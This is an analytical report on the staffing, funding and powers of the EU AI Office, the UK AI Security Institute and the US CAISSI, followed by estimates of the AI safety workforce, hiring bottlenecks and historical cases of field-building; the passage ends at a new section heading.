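On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand technical documents from any developer that offers such a model in the EU. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer must give them access, including to source code. The office can then order the developer to reduce a serious risk or, in extreme cases, to withdraw the model from the European market. Christoph (2026) ranks these among the most far-reaching powers over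 frontier AI that any government has claimed, in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion. (The maximum of 7 per cent that often appears in news reports applies to banned uses of AI, not to the rules for model developers.)

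Few people do this work. When enforcement began, the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance had 71 staff between them, and the Commission expected about 40 more posts across the two during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The office can also consult a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who can formally alert it to serious risks. The panel is valuable for hard technical questions, but its members have other jobs and cannot replace staff who follow a developer from week to week.

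There are two public estimates of how many people the office needs. In December 2024 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called for at least 200 in the safety and compliance units alone. Pour Demain, a think tank, later recommended at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph cites Pour Demain's figure as a sign that the office is short of staff, but gives no calculation to support it.

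A calculation with invented numbers shows what such an estimate depends on. It is not Pour Demain's method.

| Work | Assumption | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Following each developer | 12 developers, 6 people each | 72 |
| Evaluating new models | 24 models a year, 4 people for 3 months each | 24 |
| Formal investigations | 4 at any time, 10 people each | 40 |
| Management, computing and legal advice | | 24 |
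| Total | | 160 |

If the office ran eight investigations at a time instead of four, it would need 200 people, which is Voss's figure. If the number of new models doubled instead, it would need 184. A modest disagreement about how many investigations the office should run at once could therefore explain the whole difference between the two public estimates. A government that mainly wanted developers to send in documents could manage with far fewer people.

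Investigations are likely to make up much of the work. The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives some idea of how long they take. The Commission opened a formal case against the social network X in December 2023, within months of the law applying to the largest platforms, and fined the company €120 million two years later. An AI developer could release several generations of models in that time. As Christoph points out, the team on the case was larger than the AI Office's and could draw on the Commission's long experience with competition law.

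The planned posts would bring the two units to about 111 people by the end of 2027. Reaching 160 by the end of 2030 would then take about 16 more people a year, well below the rate planned for 2027, and reaching 200 would take about 30 a year. These figures are net of departures, so if one person in ten left each year, the units would have to hire at least eleven more people annually to replace them.

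Amendments to the AI Act have also made the office responsible for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. Pour Demain's estimate covers only the models themselves, so it may be too low for the two units' current work.

### The American centre and its changes of leadership

The United States has most of the leading AI companies but the smallest of the three government bodies. The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under President Biden. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president began to call AI "super intelligence".

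Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said when he announced the first name change that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. He wanted the centre to help American companies innovate while checking that their products were secure. The US Department of Commerce kept the centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency best known for measurement and technical standards.

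The centre's official duties still include serious safety work. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes voluntary agreements with developers and tests for dangers such as AI systems helping with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. The centre is also supposed to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation. None of these duties allows it to compel a developer to cooperate.

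In mid-2026, the American centre had about $15 million for the year, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Congress had provided $10 million, and the rest was half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years. The British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff, which would put the American centre at fewer than about 85 people if the British total was still about 250. Federal pay limits keep most salaries at the American centre below about $200,000.

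Many people in Washington think highly of this small staff. Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, previously led alignment work at OpenAI and is one of the best-known researchers in the field. But the centre has had trouble keeping a director.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead it, but he was out four days later. Transformer reports that the White House intervened, partly because of the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, which had refused to give the military unrestricted use of its models. The department's account, reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), is that it selected someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process. His replacement, Chris Fall, ran the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term,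 and a spokesman said he would bring the scientific leadership needed to evaluate frontier models.

The department did not question Burns's competence, at least in public. If his former employer was the reason, recruitment for many other posts could suffer, because much of the experience the centre needs exists only at a handful of companies. Anyone working at one of them now has to consider whether a political quarrel with that company could end a government career within a week.

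Fall resigned in July after three months as director, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November the centre still had no permanent head.

### Expertise that decision-makers could ignore

While the centre was changing directors, the administration made some of the most important decisions any government had yet made about individual AI models. It imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which took the models offline, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer found that the centre was only marginally involved. Officials briefed Fall on what the Anthropic model could do, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline, but the results apparently had little influence.

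The Commerce Department formally made the decision on Mythos and Fable. Transformer reported that the real contest was among people with access to the president, including the Treasury Secretary, the White House chief of staff, a former AI adviser and several business leaders. The centre's experts worked in the department that issued the order, but nobody had to consult them.

Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that supports many organisations working on AI safety. The article discloses this where it borrows an idea from one of the foundation's managing directors. The foundation's interest in stronger AI oversight warrants some caution about the article's argument that the centre needs more power. The account of who influenced the decision also relies partly on unnamed sources, but the Associated Press independently reported the centre's small budget and loss of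 directors.

The centre has also published less. In May the Commerce Department removed from its website a section on testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer. The ban was not complete, since the centre's website lists an assessment of a Chinese model released in mid-June. A British–American evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, appeared in July. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, quoted that evaluation in a letter to Lutnick from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). He asked why the centre had lost two directors and why it no longer published findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship in AI models, which the administration's own AI plan required it to study.

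In October the administration decided to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A Commerce Department official said Lutnick had six months earlier invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre, and a White House official spoke of problems with coordination. The following month two former officials said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

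Supporters of the move argue that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Critics fear that political staff will soften or suppress its findings to please the industry. Both could happen. An expert in the White House is more likely to be present when the president decides about a model, but Congress and the public may never learn what the expert advised.

The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. In a statement, it pointed to the president's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that he had requested from his scientific advisers. According to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. A temporary task force does not replace a permanent staff who test each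 new model, though the administration can argue that it is giving the subject more attention at a higher level.

### How Congress closed its technology office

The United States has lost this kind of expertise before. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give its members advice on science that was independent of the president's officials and of companies. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, supervised it. The OTA had about 140 permanent staff, roughly as many as the EU AI Office has today. For each large study it also brought in a panel of outside experts and people with a stake in the result.

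The OTA had no power over anyone. Its reports usually set out several options and their likely effects without recommending one, which helped it keep the trust of both parties. Some of its work still met opposition. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later Secretary of Defense, on President Reagan's plan to shield the country from nuclear missiles. Carter concluded that the prospect of a near-perfect defence was too remote to be a basis for national policy. The Pentagon's missile defence office demanded that the OTA withdraw the paper, but the OTA had other experts review it and stood by it.

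Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in 1994 and promised to cut the cost of government, starting with Congress itself. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was easy to cut because few voters supported it and it cost about $22 million a year. Critics complained that its reports often came out after Congress had voted, and that other bodies, such as the National Academy of Sciences, could do the same work. Its defenders, including some Republicans, replied that its warnings about wasteful projects had saved far more than it cost. Congress ended its funding, and it closed in September 1995 after producing about 750 reports.

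Congress took much longer to rebuild its capacity to assess technology than it had taken to dismantle it. Its audit office, the GAO, began occasional technology assessments in 2002 but did not set up a large dedicated team until 2019. In the meantime, members relied more on lobbyists, outside academics and scientists who worked in their offices on policy fellowships. Nobody can measure how much worse Congress's decisions were as a result, because many other things about Congress changed in those years.

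The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that a House committee considered in June 2026, would write CAISSI's duties into law and authorise $20 million a year for the centre. This would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre or change its purpose, but Congress could still stop funding it. The OTA had its own law and a board drawn from both parties, and Congress closed it by ending its funding, without repealing the law.

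Requiring officials by law to consult the centre might protect it better than guaranteeing its existence by law, since officials who depend on its findings have a reason to defend it. A more ambitious draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and give the centre regular work of this kind, licensing the private auditors that frontier developers would have to employ. Developers could ignore the auditors' recommendations. If developers also chose and paid the auditors, the auditors would depend on the companies they check, as Boeing employees do when they check Boeing's aircraft for the regulator.

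### Staff or authority

The table shows the latest figures for the three bodies.

| | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office | US CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 250 (August 2025), with over 100 technical by March 2026 | Over 140 (2026), of whom 71 work on safety and compliance | Probably fewer than 85 (mid-2026) |
| Funding | £66 million a year, plus £120 million promised | €46.5 million (reported in 2025) | About $15 million in 2026 |
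| Technical pay | About £65,000 to £145,000 (2025) | About $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed | Mostly below $200,000 |
| Access to models | By agreement with developers | By law since August 2026 | By agreement with developers |
| Power over developers | None | Fines and orders to withdraw a model | None |

The British institute has more influence than the American centre, although neither can compel a developer to do anything. It finds faults that companies fix or at least acknowledge, and its warnings reach the prime minister. Its larger staff probably explains part of the difference. Companies have more reason to share an unreleased model with testers who are likely to find something useful, so a competent staff can get access that the law does not provide.

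The American case supports the importance of authority, in the sense of a reliable way for a body's findings to reach the people who decide. The government had the power to stop a model and used it, but the centre lacked such a route. A body like this can have influence without legal powers as long as senior politicians want its advice, as they currently do in Britain. That influence is fragile, because a new prime minister could lose interest as quickly as the White House dropped Burns.

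Whether an agency would gain more from extra staff or extra authority depends on which it lacks. Suppose one agency makes 20 serious findings a year and officials act on one of them. Doubling its staff might raise that to two, while a rule that made officials act on half its findings would raise it to ten. Suppose another agency has strong legal powers but a small staff, so it makes only ten findings a year and officials act on nine. Perfect authority would add one more, while doubling the staff would add nine. The American centre is closer to the first agency and the EU AI Office to the second. More authority would help the AI Office little until it has enough staff to use the powers it already has.

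Three bodies are too few to settle the matter, and their governments differ in many other ways. Britain has no frontier AI company comparable to the American ones, so its ministers face less industry pressure than American officials do. The EU's powers are only four months old. None of the three bodies can yet show how much harm it has prevented. The British directors' letter suggests that even a well-funded institute has become better at measuring the danger than at reducing it.

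Government bodies can also gain powers much faster than they gain staff. The AI Office's new powers took effect on a single day, but the posts to support them will open over the following year and may take longer to fill. The United States could face a larger gap. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, told Transformer that Congress might suddenly want to strengthen the American centre after an accident or a frightening new capability. Congress could approve the money within weeks, but the centre would then be competing for experts with companies and governments alarmed by the same event.

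## How many people work on AI safety, and what employers lack

A government that suddenly wanted AI safety experts would have to recruit them from a small field whose exact size is unknown. In the most detailed count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) were doing technical research in September 2025 and about 500 were doing other work, such as policy, advocacy and forecasting. McAleese had estimated 300 and 100 for 2022.

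### Counting organisation by organisation

McAleese searched for organisations on the web and with an AI research tool. For each one, McAleese checked the staff page, LinkedIn profiles and recent research, then guessed intuitively how many FTEs worked on safety. For companies such as Google DeepMind, where most employees do other work, McAleese based the guess on the company's published safety research. The technical list had 67 active organisations with 604 FTEs, and the other list had 49 organisations with 500.

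McAleese had no figures for earlier years, so to estimate growth, McAleese assumed that every organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025. Google DeepMind, listed with 30 technical safety staff, therefore counts as having had 30 in 2010, when it was founded. McAleese then added up the staff of the organisations that existed in each year and fitted a curve, which rises by 21 per cent a year for technical staff. At that rate, their number doubles in a little over three and a half years.

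The assumption overstates the field's past size and understates its growth. One reader remembered at most 30 people working on severe risks from AI in 2015, but the curve showed about 50. McAleese's two separate estimates of technical staff, 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025, imply growth of 26 per cent a year.

Growth in non-technical work is harder to judge because the second list included organisations that the first had missed. The total rose from 100 to 500 in three years, or 71 per cent a year. But in one version of the second list, organisations that already existed in 2022 account for about 290 of 489 FTEs. If they were half their present size in 2022, the true starting figure was about 145, and growth was closer to 50 per cent a year.

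Most of the objections suggest that the total is too low. McAleese agreed with a critic that the lists count only people who work at AI safety organisations. They leave out university researchers who study the same problems without using the label, or who do so for half the week. Conference papers suggest that there are many such people. A language model sorted the papers accepted at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2026 by title and abstract, and classed 999 as AI safety research. Only 150 of the 954 with full text available had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. Many of the other authors probably write about safety only occasionally, so the number of papers can't be converted into a number of people.

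The lists are also inconsistent about large employers. McAleese credited Britain's AI Security Institute with 75 FTEs when it had about 250 staff, and the EU AI Office with 50 when it had more than 125. One version included governance staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none at Anthropic. Other counts were too high. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge was listed with 25 FTEs, although someone who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of them dealt with relevant questions.

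Another reader noticed that McAleese's new figures for past years were consistently higher than the old ones, possibly because people had worked in the field for years before anyone counted them. The reader calculated that if this pattern continues, the 2025 figure for technical staff is too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2. McAleese replied that part of the revision came from the changed assumption about how organisations grow. That is true, but the new list was also longer.

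### Other definitions and a figure for 2026

Other writers have drawn the boundary of the field elsewhere. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, counted people working directly to prevent an AI catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. About three quarters of them did technical research. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, looked only at AI companies, and Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports the resulting figure for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The loosest definition is in 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, which covers everyone focused on the most important challenges from AI. (80,000 Hours is a non-profit that gives career advice, and Hilton's estimate was made for it.)

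| Who counts | Estimate |
|---|---|
| People working directly on existential risk from AI (Hilton, January 2023) | 400, with a 90 per cent interval of 200 to 1,000 |
| Safety staff at listed organisations (McAleese, September 2025) | 1,100 |
| Full-time safety staff at four AI companies (Olson, March 2026) | 373 of more than 11,000 employees |
| People focused on the most important challenges from AI (80,000 Hours) | A few thousand |

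The estimates differ largely because of decisions about whom to include. One version of McAleese's lists had 105 FTEs at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Replacing them with Olson's 373, and including everyone at the British institute and the EU AI Office, would raise the total from 1,100 to about 1,600 without adding any academics. But as Mentat points out, Olson's figure has no clear definition of safety work, so some of the 373 may deal with everyday misuse rather than severe risks.

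There is no good count of the people working on AI safety in 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of the evidence written that spring, looked for one and listed it among the things the field should publish. In May, Marcus Abramovitch extended McAleese's figures to reach an estimate of about 1,400 people, in a comment on Luke Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). A colleague of Muehlhauser's at the foundation Coefficient Giving replied that this was probably too low, because McAleese had missed academics and company staff.

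Extending Abramovitch's trend to December gives about 1,700 people. If the whole field had grown only at McAleese's 21 per cent since September 2025, it would have about 1,400. Because the lists leave some people out, a range of 1,500 to 3,000 seems reasonable for late 2026, though this is a judgement.

All of these totals are small compared with the number of people working on other causes. One reader compared McAleese's 1,100 with the 690,900 full-time equivalents in green jobs in Britain alone in 2023. McAleese replied that comparisons can be used to justify almost any number, since the Apollo programme took about 400,000 people and the law of gravitation took one. He thought a few thousand talented and focused people could make progress on a major technical problem. The reader accepted that this might be enough but thought having too few people was much worse than having too many. Preferring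 too many makes sense if the extra people are useful, which depends on whether anyone can supervise them.

### Too few people to supervise newcomers

In late 2025 MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders. It mainly found that technical organisations lack senior people who can supervise others. Each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of the work falls, and more funding does not raise that number. The simple growth model is based on the same limit.

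Employers respond by hiring only people who need little supervision. Because they can't risk a bad hire, they rely on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from a colleague they trust, and give much less weight to interviews and publications. One complaint about ordinary academic references was that every professor calls their students brilliant. Employers are therefore short of both applicants and information about them, and some asked for standard reports from mentors on how independently each trainee had worked. Such reports would take little effort and might help good candidates whom nobody in the field knows.

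BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* also reports that the main difficulty was finding people who could lead work independently. The supply of beginners is large. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships in 2026, about twice McAleese's estimate of the size of the entire field. If employers hire only experienced people, and beginners can get experience only from those employers, the shortage of supervisors will continue.

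MATS trains newcomers and asks donors for money, so it would have gained more if employers had said they wanted as many juniors as it could supply. That makes this finding more credible. Some of the larger organisations, however, had enough supervisors but could not get permission to create new posts.

### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

MATS sorts the people whom research teams need into three types. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, published by yams, Jones and colleagues in 2024, describes these types, which come from an earlier round of 31 interviews. Connectors originate research directions by linking theory to experiments. Paul Christiano, now at the American government's AI centre, is one example. Iterators run a series of experiments, using each result to choose the next. Amplifiers understand the research well enough to take part in it but are most useful as managers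 and communicators. The types overlap, especially in experienced people.

In 2024, nearly all employers wanted Iterators most. Safety teams at frontier AI companies had long lists of experiments and needed people to run them. Organisations of about 10 to 30 people instead wanted Amplifiers most, because they had grown too large for their founders to manage everyone. Few employers wanted Connectors. A small organisation usually exists to pursue one founder's idea, so it has little use for a second person with different ideas. One interviewee also complained that many self-described ideas people lacked good ideas.

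At the end of 2025, employers still wanted Iterators, but demand for Amplifiers was growing, particularly in governance. Most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over routine experiments. They also expected to need fewer junior technical staff. The people who made these forecasts have no published record of forecasting, and when a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, MATS said it had not specifically assessed this.

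Employers may also want different types of researcher from those the whole field needs. MATS says that training people to set new research directions may be worth more than training people to work on existing ones, even though employers mostly ask for the latter. Discovery resembles a best-shot problem, in which independent attempts matter. If fifty organisations each want two more people to pursue their present idea, a survey will find a hundred vacancies for Iterators, even if all fifty ideas are wrong.

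### Managers and policy staff

In 2025, 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people who run organisations working on advanced AI. According to its *Survey results* (2025), the hardest people to find were good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. The EU AI Office, which can hire only EU citizens, has also had trouble finding people in the last group. 80,000 Hours did not publish how many respondents named each kind of person or how many people didn't respond to the survey, so the list doesn't show how large any shortage is.

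Several respondents thought that someone with one to three years of relevant experience could learn enough about AI from a short course or fellowship to get a job outside technical research. In 2024, yams and colleagues likewise found that employers often hired managers with little background in AI safety. But in 2026, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* described senior managers as particularly scarce, because employers wanted them to have both long professional experience and a commitment to the field's aims. Job advertisements attracted hundreds of applicants, but hardly any met both conditions.

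Employers may be causing part of this shortage themselves. Leaders of AI safety organisations disagree about how long an experienced manager needs to learn the subject. One organisation hired a senior professional with no background in AI safety, who learned enough within weeks and greatly improved how the organisation worked. The head of a small research organisation said finding such staff was no longer one of its main problems after it filled its last vacancy through a personal recommendation. Employers who recruit mainly through friends will find few people outside their own circle, however many there are.

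A dispute about field-builders, the people who run courses, fellowships and networks, shows the same difficulty. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* said that there were almost no pools of candidates with field-building experience outside the AI safety community. When a reader questioned this, the author explained that such people exist but are hard to reach because they have no common job title or association. Another reader called the claim astounding, since the environmental, labour and social justice movements have tens of thousands of organisers, and suggested that the field was looking in the wrong places. On either view, suitable people exist and the field has to find them, so a few good recruiters might solve the problem faster than a new training programme.

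Most of the field's training fellowships select for research. Yet of 349 leadership posts on 80,000 Hours' job board between March 2023 and March 2026, only 9 per cent called for research skills, while 52 per cent called for management skills. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* adds that AI safety researchers get little extra pay or status for becoming leaders, whereas in most companies people compete for the top jobs. Some of the missing leaders may therefore already be in the field, working as researchers because that job is more attractive.

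The evidence on policy staff is the weakest. MATS, which interviewed few governance organisations, found that many technically strong candidates did not know which government agencies exist or how officials make policy, and that people learn much of this only by working in government. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found almost no current public information on what governance organisations need, and the most thorough survey it could cite dated from 2023. Unpublished data pointed to a need for people who understand both technology and policy, and for experienced political operators. But respondents to 80,000 Hours thought one to three years of policy experience was plenty. Both could be right if they refer to different jobs, such as drafting a briefing and persuading a hostile committee.

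### Thirty to sixty grantmakers

Grants fund much of the AI safety field outside companies and governments, so grantmakers affect how many other people can work in it. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that there are 30 to 60 full-time-equivalent grantmakers worldwide. Hazell spent twenty minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. Including senior managers and advisers raises it to between 70 and 90.

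Hazell expected these grantmakers to handle more than $1 billion in total in 2026, or about $17 million to $33 million for each of the 30 to 60. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* estimated that the field had received less than $5 billion in philanthropic funding in total by mid-2026 and might soon receive that much every year. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, was trying to hire at least ten grantmakers and generalists for its work on AI and other catastrophic risks.

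Muehlhauser, who works at the foundation, wrote that for each grantmaker it doesn't hire, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. Its staff judge applications, but they also decide what is missing, such as a credible scorecard for AI companies, and look for someone to start it. This takes far more time per dollar spent than judging applications.

Abramovitch was not convinced, because with 1,400 people in the field and 50 grantmakers, there are 28 people for each grantmaker, and many of them work for companies or governments and need no grant. If a typical organisation has ten staff, that is about three organisations per grantmaker, and many grants are renewals. Muehlhauser's colleague replied that the number of grantmakers should be compared with the number of people who could work on AI safety if funded, and that much of the foundation's effort goes into finding such people.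 Abramovitch answered that if money was plentiful and good projects were scarce, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects themselves.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes made grants for another fund, asked why the foundation could not give more to good existing organisations, and named five that could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser gave several reasons, including that the foundation did not have the staff to review every grantee's finances every few months. That supports the claim of a shortage only if grants must be checked as carefully as the foundation wants. A funder that accepted quicker checks would need fewer people but waste more money. Hazell, who had worked at the foundation, thought AI safety funders were already checking less thoroughly than a year before.

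Alexander also asked why the posts stayed empty when so many bright young people were applying. Muehlhauser said that the foundation often hires people straight from university, several of whom had done very well, but that it can take only so many before it needs more experienced managers to supervise them. The grantmakers are therefore short of the same kind of people as the research organisations.

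### Whose needs the surveys record

The surveys agree, but they are not independent. They cover 38 people, 23 people and a little over ten organisations in a field where most leaders know each other, and some may have answered all three. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that it relies heavily on MATS and on grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, which helps fund MATS. Its author had been in the field for only four months. A belief from one organisation could appear in all these publications without anyone having tested it.

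A stated shortage also depends on the salary offered. An organisation that says it can't find a chief of staff may mean that it can't find one at that salary. Few of these publications cover what employers pay or how many would accept a less experienced person, so readers can't tell whether people are truly lacking or employers are reluctant to compete for them. Britain's AI Security Institute, which could offer higher pay, grew quickly.

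Surveys also miss the staffing needs of organisations that do not exist yet, such as an inspectorate that no parliament has created or the company scorecard that Muehlhauser wants somebody to start. Oil companies surveyed in the Gulf of Mexico in 2009 would probably have asked for drilling engineers, not for more government inspectors with the power to stop a well. The hiring surveys are good evidence of what would help today's AI safety organisations to grow. But to estimate how many people safety requires, one would have to start with the tasks, as in the staffing estimate for the EU AI Office, and work out who would do each of them.

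### A possible reserve in consulting firms

Employers who want experienced technical workers could look outside the field. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, searched for them in firms that sell machine-learning services to other businesses. They looked for people who could build and train a modern AI model from scratch, turn a research paper into working code, and find out why a model misbehaves. They screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403, which together had about 3.27 million employees.

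The researchers judged three million people by their LinkedIn profiles because they could not interview them all. Two people first labelled 585 profiles by hand and found 153 experts. The researchers then tested keyword searches and language models against these labels, and combined the best three of each in a statistical model that allowed for the methods' tendency to make the same mistakes. The combined model correctly identified 79 per cent of the experts and 93 per cent of the non-experts.

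That is less accurate than it sounds when experts are rare. In a firm with 100,000 employees, 100 of them experts, the method would pick out 79 of the experts and about 7,400 other employees, so only about one in a hundred of the people it picked would be an expert. Schons and colleagues corrected for this by assuming in advance how common experts are in firms of each size, from 10 per cent in the smallest to 0.1 per cent in the largest. For many of the biggest firms, they had only the totals from keyword searches.

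Their central estimate was 1,121 experts, with an 80 per cent interval from 252 to 3,165. Even 252 would be a large addition to McAleese's 600 technical FTEs. The twenty largest firms had about 400 of the experts, and 76 firms with 100 to 999 employees had about as many, so a funder would find them more easily in the medium-sized firms. The method can also badly undercount people. When the researchers tested it on Anthropic, it found 9 machine-learning researchers among 2,000 employees, which they recognised as implausibly low.

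A work trial in July and August 2025 tested whether such consultancies could do the work. The researchers approached 97 companies, of which 20 applied and eight took part. Each had three days and the equivalent of two full-time people to program a method that makes an AI model forget dangerous knowledge in stages. Two machine-learning researchers marked the results. Three firms scored above 90 per cent and earned a recommendation, two earned a conditional one, and three failed. The trial shows that some consultancies can do this work very well, but not how a typical one would do, because the eight had volunteered and been selected.

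GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both models from mid-2025, attempted the same task eight times each and failed every time, scoring between 30 and 40 per cent. AI systems have since become much better at long programming tasks, so this comparison no longer supports hiring consultants instead of using AI.

In the trial, even the most competent consultancies wanted an outsider, such as a senior alignment researcher, to set the research goals and take responsibility for the direction of the work. In MATS's terms, they offer Iterators and need a Connector to direct them. A firm of experienced engineers probably needs less of that person's time than the same number of beginners, since it can manage its own staff. But hiring ten such firms at once would still require several senior researchers, and the field already has too few.

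## How fields are built and people are trained

A field with too few senior people can recruit them from elsewhere or train its own. Donors have funded both in many subjects besides AI, in some cases long enough ago that the results can be judged. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, studied these efforts to learn how to help AI safety grow. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) reports that donors usually tried obvious methods, such as funding workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, and that these often worked. He chose cases partly because good histories of them existed, so funded fields that were later forgotten are probably missing.

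### How philosophers took over medical ethics

Until the 1960s, American doctors settled questions of medical ethics themselves. They mostly asked what was best for the patient, and the American Medical Association left each doctor to interpret its principles. Then surgeons began to transplant hearts, and in 1972 the press revealed the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Politicians and courts wanted advice on the ethical questions these events raised, but much of the medical profession saw such questions as a distraction from treating patients. Theologians and philosophers took up the subject full-time and began to call themselves bioethicists.

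The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, thinks the doctors' neglect explains this better than the new technology does. European doctors faced the same technology, but their medical societies kept control of ethics. The Royal Dutch Medical Association, for example, negotiated the practice of euthanasia with the legal authorities without giving bioethicists a major role.

American foundations funded places for the newcomers to work. The Rockefeller Foundation and others paid for the Hastings Center, which opened in 1969. It employed researchers, ran workshops, hosted visiting scholars and published what became the field's leading journal. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University, which within three years had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. They built a library, taught courses, made television programmes and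 edited an encyclopedia. Early members also wrote the Belmont Report, which set out principles for research on people, and *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which became a standard textbook.

In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84 per cent of schools required one by 1984. Doctors had written no textbooks for such courses, so teachers used the bioethicists' book.

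Hospitals adopted ethics committees even faster. In 1983 only 4.3 per cent of larger hospitals had one. A presidential commission then published a model law for creating them, and by 1985 about 60 per cent of hospitals had one. In 1988 the body that accredits hospitals began to require a committee or an equivalent. The foundations had paid to train experts, but these official steps gave the experts' ideas a permanent place in hospitals.

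Muehlhauser estimates that the early funders had spent $10 million to $20 million on all this by the end of the 1970s, and he suspects the field would have grown much more slowly without their money. He also thinks they "got lucky" in how much it changed. The funders did not arrange the scandals or the court cases, but when these came, bioethicists were among the few people who had studied the questions for years. People still dispute whether medicine became wiser as a result. The early bioethicists were more cautious than doctors about new treatments, and the laws and rulings they influenced have outlasted many of their arguments.

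### Conservative lawyers change their strategy

The donors behind the American conservative legal movement started badly. In the 1970s they funded conservative law firms, each covering a region of the country, to counter the liberal lawyers who dominated law schools and the firms that bring court cases for a cause. The conservative firms depended on local businessmen, who tended to drop their free-market principles whenever a government policy favoured their own companies. The firms could slow liberal causes but had no detailed programme of their own.

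In 1980 Michael Horowitz criticised nearly all of this in a report for the Scaife Foundation, one of the donors. He argued that the movement should organise by issue instead of region, work from Washington, depend less on business and compete for law students by showing that conservatives had moral aims too. He also advised against work that was easy to count but achieved little, such as filing briefs in other people's court cases.

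Several foundations took the advice and by the 1990s had moved their money to newer organisations. One was the Federalist Society, which conservative law students had founded in the early 1980s to hold debates and conferences. Others were law firms that won important Supreme Court cases, which the earlier firms had rarely done.

The movement's academic branch, which applies economics to law, did well from the start, largely because of one organiser, Henry Manne. He ran economics seminars for law professors and for judges, and by 1990 about 40 per cent of federal judges had attended one. He also raised money for economics students to take law degrees, and 16 of the 33 students funded went on to academic posts. The economists Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu later compared judges' decisions before and after the seminars, and found that judges used more economic language and ruled against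 regulators more often after attending. Few training programmes for decision-makers have such direct evidence of an effect, though this effect was partly political.

Muehlhauser relies mainly on a history by the political scientist Steven Teles, who concludes that the donors succeeded by making many bets, learning from failure and trusting people they knew well more than numerical targets. The same donors did better after they changed strategy after 1980, which supports the point about learning. The point about trust is weaker, since donors who trusted the wrong people probably felt just as sure of them.

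### Cryonics and its neighbours

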